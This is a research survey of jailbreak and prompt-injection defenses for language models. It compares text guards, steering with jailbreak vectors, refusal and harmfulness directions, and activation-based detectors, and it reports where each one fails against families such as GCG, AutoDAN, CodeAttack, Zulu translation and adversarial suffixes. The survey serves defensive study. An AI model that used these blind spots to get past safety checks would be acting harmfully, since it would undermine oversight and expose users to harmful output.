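The classifier that used only which words occur lost over a third of its detections, while DeBERTa lost very few. But DeBERTa's published precision implies that the share of harmless prompts it flagged rose from about 0.4% to 2.9%. There were only 376 held-out attacks. They came from new collections but hardly represented new families of attack, since they included well-known role-play scripts, a style already present in the training data.

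The same benchmark included LangKit, a released tool that flags a prompt if its embedding has a high cosine similarity to those of known jailbreaks. LangKit caught 65.4% of the attacks in the held-out group but only 40.6% in the other, more varied group. The famous role-play scripts probably explain the difference, since a list of known jailbreaks is likely to contain them, but LangKit's developers don't say which prompts they used.

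The advantage of fine-tuned language models over simpler classifiers depends on the test prompts. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained word-based classifiers, linear classifiers on fixed embeddings and fine-tuned language models on the same prompts, then tested them on three held-out collections. The fine-tuned models were strongest overall, but the simple word-based classifier was competitive with them on a collection whose harmless prompts deliberately contained suspicious-looking words.

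Holding out whole datasets matters because, with a random split, a guard can score well by recognizing where a prompt came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses 17 datasets, six containing only attacks and five containing only harmless prompts. For those eleven, identifying the dataset is enough to get the label right. Fomin's detectors read activations instead of text, and ordinary splits overstated how well they ranked attacks above harmless prompts by 8 to 16.5 percentage points. Text classifiers could use the same shortcut, since prompts from the same dataset also had more similar text embeddings than prompts from different datasets.

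### Released guards on different attacks

Outsiders rarely know which attacks a released guard has already trained on, but they can see how uneven its protection is. Fomin ran three released text guards on several kinds of attack:

| Guard | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Instructions hidden in documents | Password extraction | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% | 3.0% |
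| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 100% | 4.2% |

Llama Guard, which was trained to recognize harmful content, caught almost all plain requests for such content but less than 30% of those disguised by a jailbreak. The two perfect scores for password extraction may be misleading, because all of those prompts contained the same system message about a secret password, and a guard could have been reacting to that message.

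In *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), the gap is even wider for an earlier version of Prompt Guard, which blocked all human-written jailbreak templates but missed nearly all multi-turn attacks.

Testing a defense against a single family of attacks can therefore be badly misleading. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attacked an 8-billion-parameter guard with a genetic search, which succeeded on 3% of attempts, and with a search driven by a language model, which succeeded on 19%. The genetic search had a median of 720 tries per request and the other only 24, so more tries can't explain why the second search succeeded more often. Against a different defense, a prompt that primes the model to refuse, the genetic search succeeded on 75% of attempts and the language-model search on only 7%.

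### Same instruction, different surroundings

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested more directly which cues guards use. Most of the attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document for a model to follow when it reads the document. These aren't quite jailbreaks, since the instructions may not ask for anything harmful, but the same guards often have to catch both.

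Biswas set the thresholds of three classifiers, ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, so that each flagged 1% of harmless prompts in a standard dataset. The classifiers missed between 1% and 14% of jailbreak prompts, but they missed 69% to 97% of instructions embedded in emails or tables that told the model to change its behavior, for instance by answering in emoji or Base64. The low miss rates on jailbreaks are partly due to over-blocking, because both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 also flagged more than 16% of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak dataset.

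A two-by-two experiment then varied whether the instruction sounded harmful and whether it stood alone or inside a document. These are the average attack probabilities that the guards assigned:

| Guard | Harmless-sounding, alone | Harmless-sounding, in a document | Harmful, alone | Harmful, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
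| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

An instruction becomes an injection when it is placed in a document, so a guard that detected the mechanism should score it higher there, but the scores mostly fell. Biswas concludes that the guards respond to harmful content instead of attack structure. That conclusion fits the larger Prompt Guard 2 well, but ProtectAI v2 gave its highest score to instructions that sounded harmless.

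The text around an instruction seems to affect ProtectAI v2's score most. Biswas placed the same instructions in 600 characters of either a coherent document or meaningless padding. The average score was 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding. Since the instructions and length were the same, the difference must come from how the surrounding text read. This is some of the better evidence that a text guard's score can depend on a prompt's overall appearance, at least for injections.

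### Jailbreaks change over time

A deployed guard is exposed to new attacks gradually, and some will resemble old ones. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a guard goes out of date, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts they had collected, dated February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month of data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

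Regular retraining prevented nearly all of this, even without new human labels. Each week, Piet and colleagues used the current detector to label the latest prompts, then retrained it on those labels and the older data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this self-trained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged one. Retraining on correct labels every week did no better.

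Self-training works here because most new jailbreaks are similar enough to old ones for the detector to label them correctly. The dataset probably makes this easier than it would be in practice. Piet and colleagues made about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by combining 76 templates with different harmful requests, sampling the templates according to votes on a jailbreak-sharing website. Once the detector recognizes a template, it can catch later jailbreaks that reuse it. The dataset also leaves out multi-turn attacks and attackers who adapt to the detector.

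Self-training fails if the detector starts out too weak, because it then trains on its own mistakes. When Piet and colleagues began with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught by a detector they never retrained. A detector retrained with correct labels caught 99.8%.

Attacks from unfamiliar families are harder to catch. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on GCG and AutoDAN, neither of which was in the dataset, and it caught 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts. AutoDAN's prompts are readable, but evidently that didn't make them familiar enough to catch. Both attacks differ from human-written role-play in how they read and how they work, so this failure doesn't favor either hypothesis. It does show that a detector can be near-perfect on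 familiar attacks and still miss most prompts from unfamiliar ones.

Piet and colleagues also built an active monitor, which tests what a prompt does to a model. If a prompt has produced a harmful response, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request inside it. The monitor then inserts ten other harmful requests into the jailbreak, each from a different category of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small model. If the responses cover at least five categories of harm, the monitor labels the original prompt a jailbreak. It doesn't label a prompt that works only for its original request, or a harmful request with no jailbreak around it if the small model normally refuses the substitutes.

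| Unseen attack | Caught by the retrained detector | Caught by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, all prompts | 12% | 59% |
| GCG, prompts that produced harm | 14% | 79% |
| AutoDAN, all prompts | 9% | 40% |
| AutoDAN, prompts that produced harm | 10% | 51% |

The monitor caught more than four times as many of these attacks because it needs no examples of them. At a 1% false positive rate, it did worse than the detector on the familiar human-written jailbreaks, catching 81.5% of all attempts and 95.9% of those that produced harm. Most of its misses on GCG and AutoDAN came from the separation step, which worked poorly when part of the prompt was nonsense. The monitor also acts only after the model has produced a harmful response, and each check takes several more model calls. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest it mainly as a way to find new kinds of jailbreak, which analysts could then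 add to the detector's training data.

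## Do different jailbreaks work the same way inside the model?

Jailbreaks from different families change a model's activations in partly similar ways, and a single correction can often stop several of them. But their effects differ enough that a classifier trained on some attacks often fails to predict when a new one will succeed. The best explanation so far is that attacks stop the model from refusing, but do so in different ways. If so, a defense that acts on the loss of refusal could work against a wider range of attacks than one that has to recognize how each attack causes it.

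### What is a jailbreak vector?

To measure what a jailbreak family does to a model, researchers run the model on a harmful request P and on its jailbroken version T(P), then subtract the first set of activations from the second. Averaging over many requests removes most of what is particular to each one. The jailbreak vector for family j is

vⱼ = (1/n) Σ [ a(Tⱼ(Pᵢ)) − a(Pᵢ) ]

where a is the vector of activations at the last token of the prompt, in a chosen layer, and n is the number of requests.

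Vectors could be similar only because the prompts have similar wording or length, so researchers also test for a causal link by steering, which means editing activations while the model runs. They take a prompt from family B that normally succeeds and subtract family A's jailbreak vector from the model's activations. If the model now refuses, the two families may depend on the same internal change. Any disturbance might break an attack, so researchers also need to try subtracting a random vector of the same magnitude.

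### One family's vector stops other families

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, ran this test with 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. Their main experiments used four chat models that are easy to jailbreak. For each model, they kept only the 12 to 14 types that worked well, since a vector from a failed jailbreak would be uninformative.

The vectors all pointed in broadly similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66 depending on the model. Two control vectors were much less similar to them. One came from translating requests into Italian, which did not work as a jailbreak, and the other represented happiness.

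For the steering test, Ball and colleagues chose 20 successful prompts from each jailbreak family, so the attack success rate started at 100%. Subtracting one family's vector lowered the average success rate across all families to between 0% and 14%, while subtracting a random vector lowered it only to between 57% and 71%. These averages include the family that supplied the vector, but excluding it would raise the highest average only to about 15%. The random vector also sometimes made the answers incoherent or irrelevant, while the jailbreak vectors mostly produced clear refusals.

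The shared-mechanism hypothesis predicts the high carry-over among some of these families. Role-play, refusal suppression and prefix injection are worded differently, but all plausibly exploit competing objectives. GCG is harder to explain. Its gibberish suffixes look unlike the other attacks and are usually thought to exploit a different weakness, yet subtracting its vector cut the average success rate to 0% on all three models where Ball and colleagues tested it. Either GCG has more in common with the other families than is usually assumed, or subtracting a jailbreak vector can restore refusal without matching the attack.

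Ball and colleagues excluded attacks that used Base64 or ROT13, needed a system prompt, or took several turns. They may have had to leave out the encodings, since even GPT-3.5 Turbo could rarely read Base64. But encodings are the clearest examples of mismatched generalization, so the experiment provides little evidence that encoding attacks share a mechanism with role-play or refusal suppression.

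Steering also lowered accuracy on MMLU, by up to 2.8 percentage points on the Vicuna and MPT models and by 16 points on Qwen1.5 14B, the model on which steering stopped the most attacks. The steered models may also have become more likely to refuse harmless requests, which MMLU doesn't measure.

### Does the shared part make requests seem harmless?

Ball and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks weaken the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. To find this signal, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with most of the same words. They used the average difference in activations between the two versions as a harmfulness direction. On most of the models, activations at the end of the prompt had clearly lower values along this direction for successful jailbreaks than for plain harmful requests.

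They then removed the harmfulness direction from each jailbreak vector and repeated the steering test. The table gives average attack success rates after steering, including a smaller test on three Llama models:

| Model | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without harmfulness | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
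| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

The last two models have the same figure and the same standard deviation, so one model's numbers may be a copying error. The Llama tests used only 37 to 50 prompts from two or three attacks.

Steering with the vectors worked much less well on every model except MPT after the harmfulness direction was removed from them. It still beat the random vector on all seven models, which suggests that the jailbreaks share something else. But Ball and colleagues warn that a single direction may not capture everything the model represents about harm, so some of it may have remained in the vectors.

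Attacks that lowered the harmfulness signal more weren't reliably more successful. Poems, and prompts that surround the request with unrelated tasks, lowered the signal most, but other attacks succeeded more often. On Qwen, a role-play prompt called Evil Confidant lowered the signal relatively little but succeeded on 96% of requests.

### Probes often fail on new attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods, then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict whether an attack would succeed from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks, which can learn more complicated patterns.

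The probes did well on new prompts from attacks they had trained on. Kirch and colleagues then held out each of the most successful attacks in turn. The last column shows the range of average accuracy across three kinds of probe:

| Model | Accuracy on known attacks | Average accuracy on held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Over 80% | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Over 80% | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B | Over 80% | 74–79% |
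| Gemma 7B | At least 70% | 47–61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | At least 70% | 41–51% |

On many held-out attacks, the probes did worse than random guessing, except on Ministral, which Kirch and colleagues say had no explicit safety fine-tuning. They concluded that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features of the prompt, though they accept that there may be universal features their probes couldn't detect.

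A probe can fail on a new attack even when a shared feature exists. Success rates varied widely between methods. The median on Ministral was 26%, while AIM succeeded over 90% of the time. A probe could therefore do well on known attacks by recognizing the method and predicting its usual result, but this wouldn't help with an unfamiliar method.

The probe's threshold may also be wrong for a new attack. Suppose an attack works on 20% of requests but shifts all its prompts past the probe's threshold for success. The probe will predict success every time and be right only 20% of the time, even if it scores the successful prompts higher than the failed ones. A measure of how well the probes rank prompts would have helped distinguish this problem from a lack of shared features.

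Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to steer the models on 100 plain harmful requests. Steering away from predicted success cut average compliance from 21.0% to 4.8% with a nonlinear probe and to 15.2% with a linear one. Steering toward it with the nonlinear probe raised compliance to 41.0%. The features the probes use therefore affect refusal. But the requests contained no jailbreaks, so this experiment didn't test whether a probe trained on some attacks could stop another, as Ball and colleagues did with their vectors.

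### How both results can hold

Steering can succeed without identifying the attack. A simplified model shows why. Suppose family j changes the activations by

vⱼ = −cⱼr + uⱼ

where r is a direction that promotes refusal, cⱼ is how strongly the attack suppresses it, and uⱼ is everything else the attack does. If a prompt from family j meets the vector from family i, the activations become

a + vⱼ − vᵢ = a + (cᵢ − cⱼ)r + (uⱼ − uᵢ)

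If cᵢ is at least as large as cⱼ, steering restores all the refusal signal the model lost. The leftover difference between uⱼ and uᵢ matters only if it also affects refusal. A probe trained on the same activations can use the u terms, because they differ between attacks. If it does, it will fail on a new attack with a different u, even though steering would still work.

Moderate cosine similarities are consistent with attacks having both a common effect and differences. Suppose all the vectors had the same shared part, and their other parts were at right angles to it and to each other. A cosine of 0.5 would then mean that the shared part made up half of each vector's squared length, and the part specific to that attack made up the other half.

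Researchers interpret such cosine similarities differently. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds or because a request was underspecified. The cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, close to the range that Ball and colleagues took as a sign of a common mechanism, yet the paper treats the directions as distinct. Steering with each direction led to much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. If distinct refusal directions can have such similar effects, the success of one jailbreak vector against many attacks is weak evidence that those attacks work the same way.

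A useful control would steer jailbroken prompts with a refusal direction computed only from requests without jailbreaks. If this direction worked as well as the jailbreak vectors, the vectors' success would be little evidence about how the attacks work. Yu and colleagues' experiments suggest that it would, since restoring the refusal feature mostly stopped all four attacks they tried. Steering may still be useful as a defense, because a defender who only wants the model to refuse may not need to know how the attack works.

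### Hiding the harm or blocking the refusal

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) summarizes work by Arditi and colleagues, who introduced the idea of a refusal direction. This direction is the same difference in average activations that Yu and colleagues call the refusal feature. In 13 open-weight chat models, adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones.

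A single direction probably doesn't fully explain refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of up to five independent directions whose combinations all controlled refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found two directions about 75 degrees apart in Gemma 2 9B, each linked to a different category of refusal. An attack that suppresses one might leave the other intact.

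A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests could also conflate whether the request is harmful with whether the model is about to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated these by looking at harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, after the markers that end the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

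Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed another way to distinguish them. After a harmless request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In a discussion of their summary, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction seems to produce words that mean refusal, which may be shallower than a decision to decline. The test is therefore better evidence that the harmfulness direction represents harm than that the refusal direction represents a decision.

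All the groups of jailbreaks they examined weakened the refusal signal, but some left the harmfulness signal strong. Ball and colleagues, however, found that successful jailbreaks generally weakened the harmfulness signal. The results may differ because Ball and colleagues worked in the middle layers, where their harmfulness direction may have included some of the refusal signal. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B were most alike around layer 12 of 32 and separated in the later layers.

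The type of attack matters too. Chua and colleagues measured both signals in a late layer, just before the model began its answer:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Present | Present |
| DAN, a role-play jailbreak | Present | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Present |
| CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task | Suppressed | Suppressed |

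This is the clearest evidence that jailbreaks differ inside the model. The PAIR result is odd, though, because if the model complies even when the refusal signal is present, something besides the refusal direction must also control refusal.

Other studies fit the idea that attacks interfere at different points. According to *SpecCloak* (2026), Chowdhury and colleagues found that role-play weakens the link between recognizing harm and refusing, and Deng and colleagues found that attention heads for continuing text compete with heads for safety. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that adversarial suffixes suppress the refusal direction and redirect attention in the heads that contribute to it. Role-play and suffixes both seem to weaken refusal, which could explain why GCG's vector also worked against role-play.

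### Strengthening both signals

Chua and colleagues turned their measurements into a defense, also called HARC, which fine-tunes a model so that harmful requests activate both directions. For each harmful prompt, part of the training loss is

max(0, m − p) + max(0, m − q)

where p and q are the cosines between the model's activations and the harmfulness and refusal directions, and m is a target value. The loss falls to zero once both signals reach the target. On harmless prompts, training pushes both signals down. HARC applies the same idea to the first 32 tokens of the answer, because harmfulness and refusal signals often returned once the model had started to write harmful content.

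The training prompts were plain harmful and harmless requests, so all four test attacks were held out. A control model trained on the same requests with ordinary refusal training. These are the attack success rates, with over-refusal on XSTest in the last row:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal training | HARC | Qwen2.5 7B | Refusal training | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 15.7% | 14.0% |
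| Persuasion | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 27.5% | 4.0% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| CodeAttack | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |
| Over-refusal | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |

Refusal training did about as well as HARC against PAIR, so most of that protection didn't require the new method. HARC had a clearer advantage against persuasion attacks on Qwen and fiction attacks on both models. It also greatly reduced over-refusal.

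HARC's carry-over to CodeAttack was only 0.17 on Llama and 0.18 on Qwen, compared with at least 0.81 for every other attack. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a harmfulness signal for HARC to strengthen. On Llama 3.1 70B, HARC cut CodeAttack's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2%, a carry-over of 0.65, perhaps because the larger model detects more of the harm in the disguised request.

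These results favor mechanism over similarity as a predictor of whether a defense carries over to other jailbreaks. A defense seems to carry over when the model still represents the harm somewhere, because the defense can then connect that representation to refusal. This is not quite the same as the distinction between competing objectives and mismatched generalization. The evidence is thin because only CodeAttack suppressed both signals. CodeAttack also looks less like the plain training requests than persuasion does, so similarity could also explain the result. Chua and colleagues didn't test attackers who know about the defense.

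### Leaving the region where the model refuses

Jailbreaks could have the same effect without pushing activations in the same direction. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, propose that plain harmful requests occupy a limited region of activation space where the model refuses, and that jailbreaks move requests past the edge of this region, which they call the safety boundary.

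An analysis of 32,507 prompts in Vicuna 7B included jailbreaks from seven methods, among them GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and ArtPrompt, which hides words in pictures made of text characters. The jailbreaks were widely scattered outside the region of plain harmful requests in the early layers but clustered together in the deep layers, much as Xu and colleagues found. The attacks seem to start out differently and converge as the model processes them.

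Gao and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagreed about where and how jailbreaks act because they used too few prompts. In a two-dimensional projection of one layer, a straight line could separate 100 harmful prompts from 100 harmless ones, but not 5,000 of each. However, groups that overlap in two dimensions may still be easy to separate in the thousands of dimensions the model uses.

They also shifted the activations of harmful requests in a random direction by varying distances. With no shift, the model refused more than 99% of the requests. Refusals became less common as the distance grew, dropping sharply over a fairly narrow range. Random shifts have no attack mechanism in common, so attacks might defeat refusal simply by making the activations unusual enough. But a badly disrupted model may stop refusing and still be unable to give a useful harmful answer.

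Their defense, Activation Boundary Defense, pulls unusual activations back. In a few selected layers, it replaces an activation value x with

x′ = α tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

where μ is the average value in that layer, and α and β control the strength of the correction. Suitable settings leave values near the average almost unchanged but keep every value within α of it. Gao and colleagues chose the layers and settings using a GCG suffix that works on many requests, then tested the defense on 50 other requests. The table shows the share of attacks that failed:

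| Attack | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 7B with defense | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, with a suffix for each request | 4% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 6% | 44% | 98% | 100% |
| PAIR | 30% | 76% | 72% | 92% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 58% | 74% | 100% |

Gao and colleagues report an average of over 98% for their defense, but on Vicuna 7B it reached that level only against GCG, the attack family used to tune it. It scored 66% against PAIR, 53% against DeepInception and 40% against AutoDAN. AutoDAN and GCG both optimize their prompts automatically, so sharing that method didn't help the defense transfer much. Gao and colleagues attribute the lower scores to Vicuna's weak safety training, which they say leaves the model without a clear boundary.

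Their own measurements raise a further problem for the boundary account. Before the defense, fewer than 40% of jailbreak activations lay inside the region of harmful requests. Afterwards all of them did, yet more than half of the AutoDAN attacks on Vicuna still worked. So returning the activations to that region is not enough to make the model refuse, and how an attack changes them within the region must matter too.

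### Jailbreaks that add an image

Vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, can answer a harmful request that comes with a picture even when they would refuse the text alone. Even a blank image raised the attack success rate on one set of requests by 28% for LLaVA-1.5 7B. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that these models recognize the harm but fail to refuse. Harmful answers often included safety warnings. In the middle and deep layers, a linear classifier could also separate the activations for harmless requests, refused requests and successful jailbreaks almost perfectly.

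They defined a jailbreak direction d as the average activations on successful attacks minus the average on refused requests, scaled to length 1. They then compared the activations for each prompt with and without its image. If enough of the difference lay along d, their defense removed that part:

h′ = h − (Δh · d)d

where h is the activations with the image and Δh is the change that the image causes.

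Wei, Li and colleagues found a consistent direction when they computed it separately for three datasets with three kinds of image each. Every pair of directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. A direction computed from just 100 examples in one dataset also protected LLaVA against quite different attacks. The attack success rate fell from 76.1% to 11.3% for images optimized with gradients and from 85.2% to 14.9% for an attack that shuffles the text and image. It fell less, from 67.0% to 35.3%, for requests that hid the harmful intent in the image. Scores on three tests of ordinary ability hardly changed.

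One of the attacks, MML-B64, uses Base64, which Ball and colleagues left out. The defense cut the attack's success rate from 68.4% to 9.6%, a carry-over of 0.86. This is some of the best evidence that an encoding attack can share an internal effect with plain-language attacks.

The attacks may still work differently at first. Wei, Li and colleagues built their direction by comparing successful attacks with refusals, so it should capture whatever separates answering from refusing, however the attack got the model to answer. All their attacks also rely on an image, which may have its own effect. The defense removes only changes that an image causes, so it doesn't protect against text-only jailbreaks, and the Base64 result may not apply to them.

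## Do detectors that read activations cover unseen families better?

Activation-based detectors catch some unseen jailbreaks that text guards miss, but most of the detectors tested are still sensitive to a prompt's form. At very low false positive rates, they can miss most attacks from families absent from their reference data.

### How these detectors score a prompt

A model has to decode a disguised request before it can answer. A detector that reads the model's activations might therefore find the intent behind a prompt that a text classifier can't decode, and it might not need examples of every disguise.

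Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, built a detector called MTK on this idea. They expected harmless prompts to stay close to other harmless prompts at every layer, and jailbreaks to start near plain harmful requests and then drift towards harmless ones. MTK compares each prompt with a fixed bank of harmless and harmful references, none of them jailbreaks. At each layer, it finds the k nearest harmless references and computes

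r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σ mⱼ

where mⱼ is the number of harmful references that are closer to the prompt than its j-th nearest harmless one. This is the average position of the k harmless references in a list of all references sorted by distance. With k = 3, r is 2 if no harmful references are nearby and 4 if two of them are closer than all three harmless ones. An outlier detector, trained only on harmless prompts, then flags prompts whose values of r across the layers are unusual.

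A developer sets the threshold by scoring a calibration set of harmless prompts and picking a value that only a chosen share of the scores exceed. This share is the false positive budget. With 1,000 prompts and a budget of 1%, the threshold sits just below the ten highest scores.

Most papers instead report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.94 for MTK over ten attacks on Llama 2 7B. But a detector would also have an AUROC of 0.94 if every attack scored higher than 94% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 6%. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, that detector would catch no attacks.

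### Good ranking, poor detection

*Beyond AUROC*, a study from the University at Albany, measured how much this matters in practice. It tested MTK and three other internal detectors. The first, GradSafe, compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. The second, HiddenDetect, measures how closely the activations align with a refusal direction. The third is a linear probe trained on MTK's 800 harmful and 800 harmless references. The baseline, windowed perplexity, uses only the text and flags prompts that contain improbable strings of words.

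The Albany team ran all five on four models and twelve attack families, with thresholds calibrated on real user prompts from a dataset called ToxicChat. The table shows the average detection rate over the twelve families with a 1% false positive budget, and with a 5% budget in brackets:

| Detector | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% (57.0%) | 17.4% (74.2%) | 16.0% (60.8%) | 36.9% (55.4%) |
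| GradSafe | 22.0% (69.7%) | 20.0% (64.6%) | 17.8% (35.0%) | 21.3% (41.0%) |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% (48.8%) | 1.2% (8.5%) | 0.8% (9.4%) | 26.8% (52.9%) |
| Linear probe | 36.3% (70.5%) | 41.6% (68.3%) | 28.6% (50.6%) | 18.8% (40.3%) |
| Windowed perplexity | 17.1% (25.2%) | 16.0% (23.3%) | 12.3% (21.3%) | 8.5% (12.1%) |

With a 1% budget, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK had the highest AUROC of any detector on Llama 3, at 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks there. The much better results at 5% suggest these detectors could still help choose which prompts to send to a more resource-intensive check.

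The worst gap was for SAA (simple adaptive attacks), which put the request in a fixed template and add an optimized suffix. With a 1% budget, GradSafe caught 9.8% of SAA prompts on Vicuna, and no other combination of internal detector and model caught more than 0.4%. Windowed perplexity caught all SAA prompts on three models and 25% on Vicuna, so a simple check of surface form worked far better than reading activations for this family.

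Translation into Zulu was another common gap. With a 5% budget, MTK caught 75.2% of Zulu prompts on Llama 3 but only 3.4% on Llama 2 and 10.8% on Vicuna. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, so both may have learned too little Zulu for their activations to reflect the harm.

The choice of harmless prompts for calibration also matters a lot. When calibrated to a 5% false positive budget on Dolly, a curated set of instructions, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. On Llama 2, this threshold caught 96.5% of attacks, compared with 57.0% after recalibration on ToxicChat. Many of the extra detections therefore came from allowing more false positives. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also found that thresholds didn't transfer between datasets, and its probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless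 prompts that sounded harmful.

### Changing the suffix and the references

The Albany team then tested directly how much form affects MTK. They made 850 SAA prompts, each with a different harmful request, and compared detection with and without the suffix, using a 5% budget:

| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the suffix | 11.2% | 0.7% | 99.9% | 1.8% |
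| Suffix removed | 93.5% | 96.9% | 99.5% | 6.7% |

On the two Llama models, adding a string of tokens that doesn't change the request is enough to hide it from the detector. On Vicuna something else hides it, perhaps the template. The team reused published suffixes without optimizing them for these models, so many of the prompts may not have been working jailbreaks. That weakens a possible defense of MTK, that the suffix makes the model process the request as harmless and MTK correctly detects this change.

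A second experiment changed the references. The team replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful references with SAA-shaped prompts that didn't appear in the test, then refitted the outlier detector and reset the threshold to a 5% budget. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests. In each cell, the first figure is the detection rate for SAA and the second is the average for the other eleven families:

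| Harmful references | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| 200 ordinary replacements | 0.0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| 200 SAA-shaped replacements | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the new references raised SAA detection from almost nothing to 100% but somewhat lowered detection of the other families. On Llama 2, detection of the other families was no lower than in the control. Mistral was the exception, where SAA detection fell and detection of the other families dropped from 47.2% to 9.5%. Results on Mistral were generally unstable, and drawing a different random set of ordinary references could move SAA detection anywhere from 0% to 100%.

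Part of the explanation is that MTK flags unusual prompts, which aren't always the harmful ones. On the Llama models and Vicuna, SAA prompts had fewer harmful references nearby than harmless prompts did. The SAA-shaped references presumably changed that by giving SAA prompts harmful neighbors of the same form. Activations evidently carry a lot of information about what text looks like, since even formatting errors had an effect. Llama 2's original bank contained three badly formatted harmful references, which often ranked near SAA prompts. Across 50 random draws, MTK ranked SAA prompts better when the bank contained more of these errors (a rank correlation of 0.83).

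These results favor similarity, if that means similarity in the model's activations and includes the form of a prompt. They don't rule out mechanism, because the SAA-shaped references share both wording and mechanism with the attack. Results on nanoGCG, a different suffix attack, would help separate the two. MTK originally caught 42.9% of nanoGCG attacks on Llama 2, and if mechanism matters, adding SAA-shaped references should raise that rate. However, the published results give only the average for the other eleven families.

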